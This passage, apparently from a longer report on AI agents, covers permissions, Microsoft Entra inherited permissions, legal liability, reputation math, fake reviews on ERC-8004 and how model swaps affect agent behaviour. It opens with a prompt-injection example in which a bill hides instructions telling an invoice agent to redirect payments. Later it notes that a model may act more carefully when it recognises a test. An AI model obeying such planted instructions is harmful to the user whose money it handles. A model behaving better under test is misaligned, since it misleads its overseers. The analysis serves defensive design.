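One reason for the stricter rule is the *confused deputy problem*, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing permissions it legitimately holds. An incoming bill might contain hidden instructions for the invoice agent to send all future payments to a new account. The access check will allow this if the agent has standing permission to change payment details, but if the agent needs permission for each change, the user has a chance to notice. A good reputation is limited protection, because an agent can handle thousands of legitimate bills well without ever receiving a fraudulent one.

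Tomašev and colleagues reserve standing permissions for actions that are low-stakes and reversible. They list drafting an email as reversible and sending one outside the organisation as irreversible, so sending a two-line acknowledgement meets the first condition but not the second. Most users would probably allow it anyway, which suggests that reversibility matters less when little is at stake.

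### When a score unlocks a permission

In the same framework, an agent can qualify for a standing permission by belonging to an organisation, holding a safety certificate or having a high enough reputation score. An agent could therefore gain access without any person having considered whether that particular agent should have it, and when it qualifies by score, its reputation seems to serve as the permission.

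A reputation score doesn't quite replace an explicit grant, because someone has to write the rule that gives agents access based on their scores. For example, a rule that any agent with a score above 0.9 may read a company's price list is itself a grant. The score only determines which agents the grant covers, and the person who wrote the rule is still responsible for it.

In practice, the rule's author has handed part of the decision to whoever calculates the score. If that organisation starts giving more credit for easy tasks, some agents will gain permissions even though they haven't improved and nobody has changed the rule. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could inflate its score by accepting only simple tasks. A platform that sets one threshold for all its users would also override the private thresholds that the framework is supposed to preserve.

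The Trust Graduation Protocol avoids these problems for actions with outside effects, because a principal always has to make the grant. That seems right for payments and messages to customers. Requiring a person's approval to read a price list would add delay and hardly any safety. Tomašev and colleagues propose unlocking by score only for such low-stakes work.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that if an agent's score dropped suddenly, the system would immediately cancel its access, along with the access of any agents further down the chain. Automatic cancellation is easier to defend than automatic permission, since a mistaken cancellation usually causes only a delay. But an agent that loses access halfway through a payroll may leave half the staff unpaid, and a competitor could try to trigger a cancellation with false complaints. The framework is a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues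 report no trial of it.

### Passing on part of a permission

Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent that delegates work pass on only the permissions the subtask needs. Suppose the email agent starts a helper to search ten years of correspondence. The helper needs to read the archive, but not to send or delete anything. If it then starts a second helper to translate six old letters, that one needs access only to those letters. Authority can therefore only shrink as work moves down the chain, which limits the damage if someone takes control of an agent at the far end.

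Permission to do a task needn't include permission to delegate it. An agent may search an archive very well but judge other agents poorly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest setting separate limits on which permissions an agent can pass on, and having an outside verifier approve the transfer if the agent can't judge the recipient.

Reputation doesn't shrink in this way. The translator might have a far better reputation than the email agent, but it could still get only the authority the email agent had to give. Being chosen by a reliable agent also doesn't make a careless helper careful. The user may know nothing about the helper except what the email agent reports, so she depends on the email agent's ability to check other agents' work, which is a different skill from writing good replies.

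For long chains, the framework includes *liability firebreaks*, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything the agents below it do or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. The user might never have considered whether strangers' software should read her old letters, and an agent that stopped at a firebreak would at least ask her.

### Permission for agents that do not exist yet

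A rule that covers every agent with a high enough score also covers agents that nobody has built yet. Organisations can already make such advance grants without using scores. Organisations use Microsoft Entra to control which accounts can reach which data, and its Agent ID feature gives AI agents their own accounts, called *agent identities*.

Each agent identity comes from a *blueprint*, which is a template. When an organisation adopts a blueprint, it gets a local entry for it, the *blueprint principal*, to which an administrator can grant permissions. (This "principal" is an account, not a person for whom an agent acts.) As Microsoft explains, an agent inherits a permission from its blueprint if two conditions hold:

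1. The blueprint's settings list the resource as inheritable. One such resource is Microsoft Graph, through which software reaches data such as user profiles and tasks.
2. An administrator has granted the permission to the blueprint principal in that organisation.

If both hold, "all present and future" agents created from the blueprint receive the permission automatically. If the setting for a resource is "all allowed", they also receive any permissions for that resource that an administrator later grants to the blueprint principal. This is meant to let a company that runs the same agent in twenty departments approve its permissions once instead of twenty times.

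Developers can keep sensitive permissions off the list that agents inherit. In one of Microsoft's examples, Lin builds an agent that a few administrators use for sensitive tasks. The agent needs powerful permissions, but Lin doesn't make them inheritable, so that each installation requires a new decision. The blueprint's developer chooses which permissions are inheritable, and the administrator decides whether to consent. An administrator who would rather judge each agent separately can grant permissions directly to one agent identity, and they apply only to that agent.

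Microsoft also bars agents from some permissions altogether. When Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities, Entra blocked 97.

Neither condition concerns how well any agent has worked. If the first agent from a blueprint mishandles the staff records, the second will still receive the same permissions unless someone intervenes. Inheritance in Entra therefore has the same practical effect as full transfer, but doesn't require anyone to have judged the first agent reliable.

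### What has the administrator agreed to?

Suppose an administrator approves a blueprint in January for one agent that reads staff profiles, and by June there are forty agents built from it. The administrator agreed to what agents from this blueprint may do, but never approved the other thirty-nine agents or considered how many there should be, who should create them or what they are for.

A landlord who gives a cleaning company a key has agreed to let in whichever cleaner the company sends. This is reasonable if the company chooses its cleaners well and the landlord can find out who has been in the flat. Both conditions can be hard to meet in Entra.

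In Compass Security's tests, a blueprint principal could always create new agents, even when the administrator's tools showed no consent to this. If a blueprint belongs to an outside supplier, the supplier holds the credentials and can use them to create more agents inside the customer's organisation. Those agents inherit whatever the customer's administrator has approved for inheritance, so the administrator relies on the supplier to keep its credentials safe for as long as the grant lasts.

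It is also hard to see what each agent can do. According to Microsoft's documentation, inherited permissions do not appear on an agent identity in the Entra admin centre or through Microsoft Graph. They appear only in the agent's *token*, the temporary digital pass it presents when it uses a resource. An administrator who opens an agent's entry and sees no permissions could easily conclude that the agent has none. According to Compass Security, finding the inherited permissions requires checking both the blueprint's settings and the permissions granted to the blueprint principal.

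Even the list of permissions that administrators review when they first approve a blueprint can be incomplete, because a developer can leave one off and request it later, perhaps for an optional feature. An administrator still has to consent, but if the resource is inheritable, consent for one new feature gives the permission to all forty agents.

Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* advises organisations to check which inherited permissions their agents use, remove the rest, and record why each one is inheritable and who approved it. Those records would show who made the grant, but not whether anyone considered a particular agent. An advance grant seems reasonable when the agents are nearly identical and the permission is modest. For more powerful permissions, the administrator would want at least an expiry date, a limit on the number of agents and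 a notice whenever someone creates one.

### What "inherited trust" often means

Saying that the thirty-nine later agents inherited the administrator's trust often means only that the organisation's existing access controls apply to them. They sign in through the same system, and the same rules give them access to some data and keep them from the rest.

The difference would show if the earlier agents had done badly. New agents that inherited trust would start with less of it. In Entra, the new agents would still have the same permissions, so they inherited permissions rather than trust.

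The word "trusted" often has this narrower sense in computer security. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) write that organisations need identification, authentication and authorisation to ensure that agents are "known, trusted, and properly governed". Identification establishes which agent is acting, authentication proves it, and authorisation settles what the agent may do. The invoice agent could pass all three checks and still do its job badly.

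The draft outlines a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to AI agents. One is OAuth, which lets a program act through someone's account with a limited token. The project would link each agent to the user it acts for and log the agent's actions under its own identity, so that people remain accountable for what it does. The draft covers only grants and does not discuss reputation. The project's first phase also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, for which evidence about reputation would be most useful to an organisation.

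Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can apply *least privilege*, the rule that an agent should have only the access it needs, when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. The invoice agent's user has this problem even with a single agent she chose herself. If she permits only what she can foresee, the agent will interrupt her constantly, but if she permits more, she is agreeing to actions she hasn't imagined, much as the administrator agreed to agents that didn't exist.

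NIST took comments on the draft until April 2, 2026, and received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). That notice, for a conference session on November 10, still described the work as a planned project.

### Who answers for harm

In English law an AI agent can't be liable for anything, although Tomašev and colleagues write of agents that accept liability for other agents. *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how existing law applies when AI causes harm that nobody intended. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published this legal statement on July 7, 2026. It isn't binding, but it is likely to be influential because courts have decided few such cases. It starts from the principle that AI systems have no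 legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on people and companies, as Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains. A liability firebreak would therefore work in England only if a person or company behind the agent agreed to pay.

The statement concludes that a developer, a deployer or both would very probably be liable for harm that an AI causes when it acts autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the most important factors, which are the AI's capabilities and limitations, its "level of autonomy", and how much supervision people exercised or should have exercised.

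A grant affects two of these factors, though it is not one of them itself. When the user lets the invoice agent send reminders alone, she raises its autonomy and reduces her supervision. If the agent sends alone because she never changed a permissive default, its autonomy is just as high. It would probably help her little to argue that she had never decided to allow it, or help the administrator's employer to argue that nobody had approved the fortieth agent individually.

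She also couldn't simply blame the agent. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the statement compares an autonomous AI to a child. An adult whose carelessness led to a child's act can still be liable, even if the child acted deliberately, because courts don't usually treat the child's act as breaking the chain of causation.

If a human bookkeeper wrongs a customer at work, the employer can be liable without being at fault. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that nobody can have this *vicarious liability* for an AI system, because it isn't a legal person. A customer who wants compensation from the user of an AI system would usually have to rely on a contract or show that she was careless.

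Evidence about the agent then helps to show whether the user was careless. Suppose the invoice agent threatens a customer with legal action over a bill the customer has already paid. If the user had seen the same mistake in earlier drafts, the harm was foreseeable, and she was probably careless to let the agent send reminders without her review. If she had instead checked hundreds of reminders herself and found them good, that would help her defence. The agent's good reputation might also help a little, by making her decision look more reasonable, but it wouldn't shift responsibility to the people who had praised the agent.

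Her own records could also count against her. If she lost money and sued the developer, a court could reduce her damages for *contributory negligence*, meaning she was partly at fault. One of the statement's examples is a user who fails to intervene when errors first appear. A log that shows six wrong totals in March and an unchanged permission in April could be evidence that she did the same.

Some claims may fail because nobody can prove what caused the harm. The Law Gazette reports that the statement predicts possible "liability gaps" where autonomous systems make the decisions. Forty agents with the same inherited permissions could make causation even harder to prove, since a victim might be unable to show which of them acted. The logging that Booth and colleagues propose would help because it ties each action to one agent.

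## Can reputation or a recommendation vouch for an unfamiliar agent?

Before the user installs the invoice agent, she could ask another business owner about it or look up its ratings. She could even ask her email agent, which has handled her correspondence well for months.

### Good workers can be poor judges

Suppose the email agent recommends the invoice agent. The email agent's good replies don't show that it can judge other agents, and the user has never seen it choose one. Jøsang and Bhuiyan, in *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, call trust in someone's work *functional trust* and trust in their recommendations *referral trust*. In their example, Alice asks Bob to suggest a car mechanic and Bob suggests David. David can fix the car without knowing any other mechanics, and Bob doesn't need to know how to fix it to recommend him.

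Even an honest and well-informed recommender can mislead. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, imagines that Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has looked after his car well. Carol takes special trouble over Bob's car because she would like to go out with him, so Alice gets worse service than he does. A developer could produce the same effect by running its best model for large customers, who then recommend the agent to small customers who get a weaker model.

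A relation is *transitive* if it holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. For example, if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cleo, Ann is taller than Cleo. Trust isn't transitive, and Christianson and Harbison (1997) argue in *Why isn't trust transitive?* that a security system shouldn't treat it as if it were. Otherwise B could add to the list of parties that A trusts without A's consent or even knowledge. The email agent might decide to trust a translation service, and its user would then be trusting that service too, even though she had already concluded that it was a fraud.

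Christianson tries to prove that trust is transitive to see where the proof breaks down. Alice reasons that if Bob knew what Carol had told her, he would believe it, and since she trusts Bob's judgement, she should believe it too. But Carol's words may mean something different to Bob. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol keeps a spare copy of Bob's secret key and has to destroy it in an emergency. She gives Alice a string of characters and asks her to tell Bob that it is his key. Bob understands this as a signal that Carol has destroyed her copy, while Alice wrongly believes that the string is his key. Similarly, a helper's summaries may be good enough for the email agent, which knows that the helper ignores attachments, but mislead the user, who doesn't know this.

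Unlike trust, reliance passes along a chain of agents. If the email agent starts a helper to search old correspondence, the user relies on the helper whether or not she has heard of it. As Christianson points out, she doesn't have to trust the helper if she can check its result. She can easily check a letter it found by opening it, but she can't easily tell whether it missed any.

### How much is a recommendation worth?

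Jøsang's *subjective logic* includes a rule for discounting recommendations. An opinion in this system has three parts that add up to 1: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). Someone who has seen r successes and s failures has

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

This is the beta model again in another form. Eighteen successes and no failures give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1.

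Now suppose A has an opinion of B as a recommender, and B has an opinion of C's work. Jøsang and Bhuiyan calculate A's opinion of C as follows:

- A's belief in C is A's belief in B times B's belief in C.
- A's disbelief in C is A's belief in B times B's disbelief in C.
- The remainder is uncertainty.

For example, the user has a friend whose last 18 recommendations all turned out well, and the friend has seen the invoice agent handle 18 invoices without a mistake. The user's belief in the agent is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and her uncertainty is 0.19. If the friend is only passing on the experience of an equally reliable acquaintance, her belief falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The last column of the table shows how many successes she would have had to see herself to hold the same opinion.

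| Links in the chain | Belief | Uncertainty | Equivalent successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (her own experience) | 0.900 | 0.100 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.190 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.271 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.651 | 1.1 |

Doubts about the recommender leave the user uncertain about the agent, but they never count as evidence against it. This is sensible, because a friend who praises everything gives the user no reason to think the invoice agent is bad.

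The rule also prevents a recommendation from counting for more than the user's experience of the recommender's advice. Even if the friend had seen a million perfect invoices, the user's belief would rise only to 0.9, the level she would reach after 18 successes of her own. She has no experience of the email agent's advice, so the rule gives its recommendation no weight. This is probably a little harsh, since an agent that writes careful replies may well read product descriptions carefully too. But giving its advice the weight of hundreds of good emails would be a much larger mistake.

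Several recommendations are worth more than one. If two friends each leave her with a belief of 0.81, Jøsang and Bhuiyan's rule for combining opinions gives 0.895, almost as good as 18 invoices of her own. The rule adds up the evidence, so it works only if the friends drew on separate experiences. If they both heard about the agent from one acquaintance, she would count that acquaintance's evidence twice. To avoid this, Jøsang and Bhuiyan either drop the least certain of the overlapping chains of recommendations or divide the shared evidence among the chains. Neither method helps if the recommendations come from two AI agents that run on the same model, because the agents can miss the same problems even if they have never exchanged an opinion.

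### One score for everyone

Discounting gives each user her own answer, which depends on whom she knows. Many reputation systems instead publish a single score that is the same for everyone. A well-known example is EigenTrust, which Sep Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for networks where computers exchange files directly and some of the files are fake or malicious. It works in four steps:

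1. Each computer subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other computer it has dealt with, and treats a negative result as zero.
2. It divides these numbers by their total so that they add up to 1. This prevents a computer from gaining influence by handing out enormous scores.
3. To judge a stranger, it asks the computers it knows and weights their answers by its own scores for them. If it gives X a score of 0.75 and Y a score of 0.25, and they give the stranger 0.4 and 0, the stranger gets 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.3.
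4. It then brings in the computers that X and Y know, and so on outwards.

If the network is well enough connected, every computer ends up with the same list of scores, however different their first impressions were. (In mathematical terms the list is an eigenvector, which explains the name.)

The third step assumes that a computer that does good work also judges others well. A computer that supplies genuine files gains influence over everyone else's scores, so an attacker can supply genuine files from one machine and use it to vouch for another that spreads malware. Attackers can also form a group whose members praise only one another. In response, the designers reserve part of the weight for a few computers they trust from the start.

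The first step also gives a computer that has sent out nothing but malware the same score, zero, as one that nobody has tried. The owner of the computer that sent malware therefore loses nothing by starting again under a new name.

### Throwing away a bad name

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much a community loses when anyone can do this. In their model, people meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma. Both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they betray each other. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 2 and the victim loses 1. In each round, a fixed share of players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see every name's full history, but anyone can take a new name for free.

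If names were permanent, players could trust newcomers and punish anyone who had just betrayed someone, but when new names are free, a traitor can come back as a newcomer. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers always cooperate with established players, who sometimes betray them, which makes a name with a good history worth keeping. If a tenth of the players leave in each round, established players must betray newcomers in about 58% of rounds to deter cheating. The average payoff is then about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

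Players could avoid mistreating newcomers by agreeing that everyone will stop cooperating as soon as anyone betrays. That threat would sustain cooperation among perfect players, but a single mistake or troublemaker would end it for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than dues do. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.) Established players must do enough better than newcomers to make starting over under a new name unattractive, and the most efficient way to create that gap is to transfer something from newcomers to established players.

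The proof assumes that fewer than 30% of players leave in each round and that all players are equally able to cooperate, so reputation affects only their motives. In the model, starting newcomers on small tasks is more wasteful than charging them dues, because nobody gains what the newcomer gives up. But a user who starts the invoice agent on small tasks learns how good it is, a benefit the model leaves out because it assumes equal ability. The result therefore supports suspicion of agents whose makers could cheat and disappear, but it has little bearing on an agent from a company that can't easily change its name.

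One remedy Friedman and Resnick consider is to charge for every new name, which makes it safe to trust newcomers immediately. However, a fee high enough to deter the rich may keep out the poor. A fraudster who expects to make $10,000 from an AI agent will pay $100 to register it.

The other remedy is an identity that nobody can replace. An intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them one name per community. Using a *blind signature*, the intermediary certifies the name without seeing it, much like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. People can still join under an ordinary name, but others will treat them with suspicion.

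Giving each agent a permanent name would achieve little, because a developer can create a thousand agents for almost nothing. The name has to belong to the person or company behind the agents. Otherwise, the developer can profit from luck. Suppose a developer starts 100 agents that each get 80% of jobs right. After ten jobs, about 11 will have a perfect record, and the developer can advertise those and shut down the rest.

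### Inventing satisfied customers

In Friedman and Resnick's model, all players can see what really happened. Most rating systems have only customers' reports, so a developer can also use easily created identities to create fake customers. Security researchers call this a *Sybil attack*, and it works especially well against a score that weights all reviewers equally.

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, limit the damage fake identities can do by making trust depend on who is asking. Each agent sets a monetary limit on its trust in each agent it knows. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the payer to the recipient, directly or through others. An attacker's fake identities can declare unlimited trust in one another, but every route to them from an honest agent crosses a link that an honest agent created. In one example, the fakes trust one another up to 1,000,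 but honest agents have extended only two links of 10 each to the attacker's group, so they can never have more than 20 at risk at once.

A payment reserves the trust along its route. A good outcome frees that trust for later use, and a complaint destroys it. Hostile customers might therefore make false complaints to use up honest agents' trust in one another. But they must first pay honest agents to gain access, and the damage they can do is limited to a fixed multiple of what they have paid. In tests on a prototype with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within this limit. Approving a typical payment cost about 4 to 21 cents.

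This protects buyers but doesn't help them identify good newcomers. A new provider has no incoming links, so it must pay a fee to get its first one from a small group of agents that the system trusts from the start. This fee is similar to Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, and someone still has to choose the trusted agents.

### ERC-8004: a public record for AI agents

Zhang and colleagues designed their system partly because of problems with ERC-8004, a proposed standard for keeping public records of AI agents on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together). *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) describes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a description of its services. The reputation registry is for customers' feedback, and the validation registry is for independent checks, such as another party rerunning the same job.

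The first two went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined them on three blockchains up to May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
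| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Registrations have grown quickly. Blockchain markets had more than 550,000 agent identities by October, according to Zhang and colleagues, but most of the identities that Xiong and colleagues examined were placeholders. Xiong's team found no validation registry in operation, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) omits this registry for lack of meaningful data.

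Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, since a platform might pay its customers' fees, but many of the largest groups gave long lists of agents the same scores and labels, as automated accounts would. Where an agent also had other reviews, the flagged ones typically raised its score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

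Faking a review is easy because the software's only rule about who may post bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, and an owner can get round this by opening another account. The 2025 draft required agents to authorise each customer before accepting their feedback, which would have kept out hostile strangers, though an owner could still have authorised fake customers. The live version accepts ratings from strangers. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain includes no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid the agent or given it a task.

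The numbers are hard to compare. Under the label "review", some people rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, and some entries under other labels are revenues in dollars. The registry puts almost no limits on values, and its built-in summary is a plain average, so one rating can outweigh all the others. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Even if the software capped ratings at 100, one extra top rating would lift the typical agent's average above 90.

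The standard's designers warn that unfiltered averages are easy to fake, and they expect other services to work out which reviewers deserve attention. Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting each funding source's influence and requiring proof of a real transaction. Requiring proof may help less than it seems to, because an owner can pay the agent from a second account and get the money back, minus fees.

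An honest score may also fail to describe the agent a customer meets. ERC-8004 identities are tokens that people can sell, so a buyer can attach a worse agent to an identity with a good history. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that the identity doesn't include the underlying model, although behaviour can depend heavily on it. Reputation also hasn't proved very portable so far. Xiong and colleagues studied agents registered on more than one blockchain and found no significant correlation between their scores on different chains.

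### Credentials and certificates

A signed credential is narrower evidence than ratings collected from anyone. It records one statement by a named issuer, for example that an agent has passed a bookkeeping test. A digital signature lets a customer's software confirm who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Decentralized Identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, can support such signatures by linking an identifier to the keys needed to check them. An ERC-8004 file can list one of these identifiers, but Xiong and colleagues point out that they establish an agent's identity and not its conduct.

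A statement can be worthless even if its signature is genuine. A developer can set up its own issuer, or show only favourable credentials. It can also give an agent's signing key to a different agent, which will then pass the same identity check. If the user has never heard of the issuer, someone else has to vouch for it, which brings back the problem of chains. Christianson describes a hierarchy of bodies that certify encryption keys, in which a user who needs one stranger's key has to trust every body in the hierarchy.

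*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that record an agent's autonomy level, which both developers and other agents could read. If the email agent were choosing a helper to work overnight, it would be useful to know that a candidate stops for approval before every consequential action, since the user would be asleep and unable to approve anything.

A developer could game such a certificate by tuning an agent to the certifier's test tasks, or by replacing the model after certification without reporting the change. Even if the developer did neither, the user would learn little from the certificate about how the invoice agent would handle her own customers, tax rules and late payers.

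## When does a changed or copied agent count as a new one?

A developer can replace the model inside the email agent and leave its name, notes and permissions unchanged. Whether the user then has a new agent depends on why she is asking. If she is asking whether her arrangements with it still hold, such as seeing every message to a former business partner before it is sent, the surviving notes and settings may be enough. If she is asking whether she can keep skipping her review of routine drafts, the answer depends on whether the agent behaves as it did before.

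*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) uses the first of these senses. It defines a persistent agent as an identity record, a memory and the agent's own code, including its instructions and tools, all with a traceable history. The agent stays the same even if the model, server and chat app change. Zhao and Zhao moved one agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and also to another host and chat app, and it kept its memory and task history. By their definition it was the same agent throughout, but they don't claim that it behaved the same way. A track record is evidence about behaviour, so it can stop applying to an agent that is still the same one by this definition.

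### What can change under one name

| What changes | Example | What the user can still infer from the old record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A newer model writes the replies | Which messages come in and which replies she accepted; the success rate counts only at a discount |
| Instructions | She tells the agent to offer late payers more time | Its reliability on messages that the new instruction doesn't affect |
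| Tools | The agent gains the ability to delete mail | How well it does what it could already do, but nothing about deleting |
| Memory | Someone clears its notes | Mainly how it did in its early weeks, before it had many notes |
| Tasks | Customers start to complain more | Its success rate for each kind of message, but not its overall rate |

An agent's success rate can change because its tasks change, even if its software stays the same. Suppose again that the agent gets 99% of acknowledgements right but only 60% of replies to complaints. If complaints grow from a tenth of its mail to half, its overall success rate falls from 95% to about 80%.

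The effect of a new model is harder to predict. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same files, which contained a description of a rule-abiding office assistant, memories of resisting pressure and a set of rules. Each model chose what to do in scenarios from 12 regulated fields, and then a follow-up message challenged its choice. After the challenge, Gemma complied with the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Restarting the same model with the same files changed these rates by less than one point. Replacing Gemma with GLM would therefore roughly double the violations, from 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, while switching between GLM and DeepSeek made no detectable difference.

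Asking the models would not have revealed this, because all three professed a strong commitment to the rules in every run. Telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed and that it should hold to its established principles didn't help either.

The description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but did not significantly change that of the other two models. So instructions that a user has tuned for one model may have little effect on the next. The effect of notes can also depend on the model. Kang and colleagues describe a study by Goyal and Ray in which notes in a fixed format survived a model upgrade well, but condensed notes in ordinary language raised or lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 points, depending on which model replaced which.

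### Copies with different memories

Suppose the user sets up a second instance of her email agent for another mailbox. If she copies the first agent's notes, the two instances start out identical, and the first one's record applies to the second to the extent that the two mailboxes receive similar mail. If the second instance starts without notes, the first one's early weeks are a better guide than its later record. Either way, the two become less alike as they accumulate different memories.

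Memory can greatly affect how an agent behaves. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model do the first part of a series of linked tasks, then gave its full history to another model, which did the rest in the same harness. On shopping tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B normally searched with short queries. When it inherited the history of a larger model from the same family, it wrote more detailed queries, and its success rate on the remaining tasks was about 35 percentage points higher than with its own history. The gap between the two models' success rates had been nearly 50 points. Bad habits carried over too. After inheriting the small model's history, the larger model mentioned checking its work about as rarely as the small one did.

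Part of the improvement came from inheriting better purchases, since later tasks depended on earlier ones. But a smaller effect remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures. Summarising the history also reduced the effect, so an agent that keeps short notes instead of full transcripts will probably pick up fewer habits.

When one copy fails, the user has to find out why before she can tell whether the failure should count against the other. If the copy confuses time zones because of a flaw in the model they share, the mistake should count against both. If it was rude to a customer because of a mistaken note, the rudeness should count only against copies that have the same note.

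### Re-running the old cases

*Earned, Not Configured* (shyanming, July 2026) proposes that trust belongs to a combination of task, harness and the evidence collected with a particular model. Under this rule, when the model changes, the evidence stops counting until someone has re-run past cases with the new model and compared the results. It argues that a full reset would throw away months of evidence and make upgrades impractical, while keeping the whole record would ignore that the evidence came from the harness running the old model.

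The user could take 100 old messages, have the new model draft replies without sending them, and compare the drafts with the replies she approved at the time. This is a better use of the old record than just giving it less weight, because the drafts show how the new model behaves.

Somebody has to read the new replies, because a reply can differ in every word from the approved one and be just as good. Longer exchanges are harder to compare, since the customer's next message answered what the old model wrote. A hundred cases may also be too few. Kang and colleagues ran each model 480 times in each condition. At the rates they measured, Gemma would break the rules about three times in 100 cases and GLM about six times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

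Re-runs also cover only what has already happened. If no customer has ever written in Portuguese, re-runs won't test the new model's Portuguese. The essay suggests re-running the record's "greatest hits", but the user should also include drafts she rejected and some routine messages, because the new model may fail on cases that the old one handled easily. A new tool has no past actions to re-run, so shyanming recommends requiring human approval for any action nobody has classified, and putting this rule in the code so that nobody can bypass it by leaving a setting blank.

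A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and a batch of last year's email is easy to recognise as one. If the model takes more care with that batch than with new mail, the results will overstate how well it handles new mail. Re-runs are therefore more useful for rejecting a bad model than for approving a good one. The user should also read some of the new model's draft replies to newly arrived mail before she lets it send anything.

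### Why a better model can break good habits

As with the user who checked only messages that mention a time, a more accurate model can let more errors through if it fails in new places. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* measures this with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right:

C = (cases that both get right) / (cases that the old system got right).

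Suppose the old model handles 90 of 100 messages correctly and the new one handles 93, but the new one fails on 6 that the old one got right. The new model then handles 84 of the old model's 90 correctly, so the score is about 93%.

The new model is right on 93% of all the messages. It succeeds on 9 out of 10 of the messages the old model got wrong, and does only slightly better on those the old model got right. Knowing which messages the old model got right therefore barely helps predict which ones the new model will get right.

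If the six new failures are all among drafts that the user has learned to send without checking, six customers get a bad reply. She had good evidence for not checking those drafts, but it was about the old model. The paper therefore also defines compatibility for an individual user, which requires the new system to be right wherever she relied on the old one and it was right.

The same paper tested the problem on people who judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI. They gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and gained nothing if they worked out the answer themselves. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. People did better than with no update if it introduced no new kinds of error, but worse if it did, because they had to learn again when to rely on the AI.

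Ordinary retraining can produce very low compatibility scores. One model that predicted deaths in hospital improved when researchers trained it on 5,000 examples instead of 200, but its compatibility score was only 40%. Developers can penalise new errors during training, although aiming for very high compatibility makes the model somewhat less accurate.

An agent's results can vary even when nothing has changed, so before attributing a difference to the update, the user should run the old model twice and see how closely the results match. She should compare them case by case, because similar overall rates can hide differences. GLM and DeepSeek, for example, complied about equally often but may have broken the rules in different scenarios.

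Small changes can add up, too. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) notes that an agent's attributes may stay nearly constant over short periods and still change over longer ones. If each of ten updates fails on 2% of the cases that the previous version got right, the tenth could fail on about a fifth of the cases that the original got right. It is safer to compare each new version with the one that earned the trust than with the one just before it.

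### How users respond to updates

People often can't tell that a model has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath*, asked 252 people to match portraits from the American Civil War using either an older or a newer face-recognition model. The model could change between searches without notice. Participants reported a change 57% of the time when there had been one and 62% of the time when there hadn't. The newer model retrieved 76% of the correct matches, against 54% for the older one, but people identified only slightly more of the correct matches it showed them, 63% against 56%. Those who believed the model had changed scrolled through about two more results and otherwise worked as before.

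People who have built their work around a model may notice more. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users of GPT-4o who had learned its quirks and developed elaborate ways of prompting it. When OpenAI withdrew it, they felt this effort was wasted, and many also found its successor less competent.

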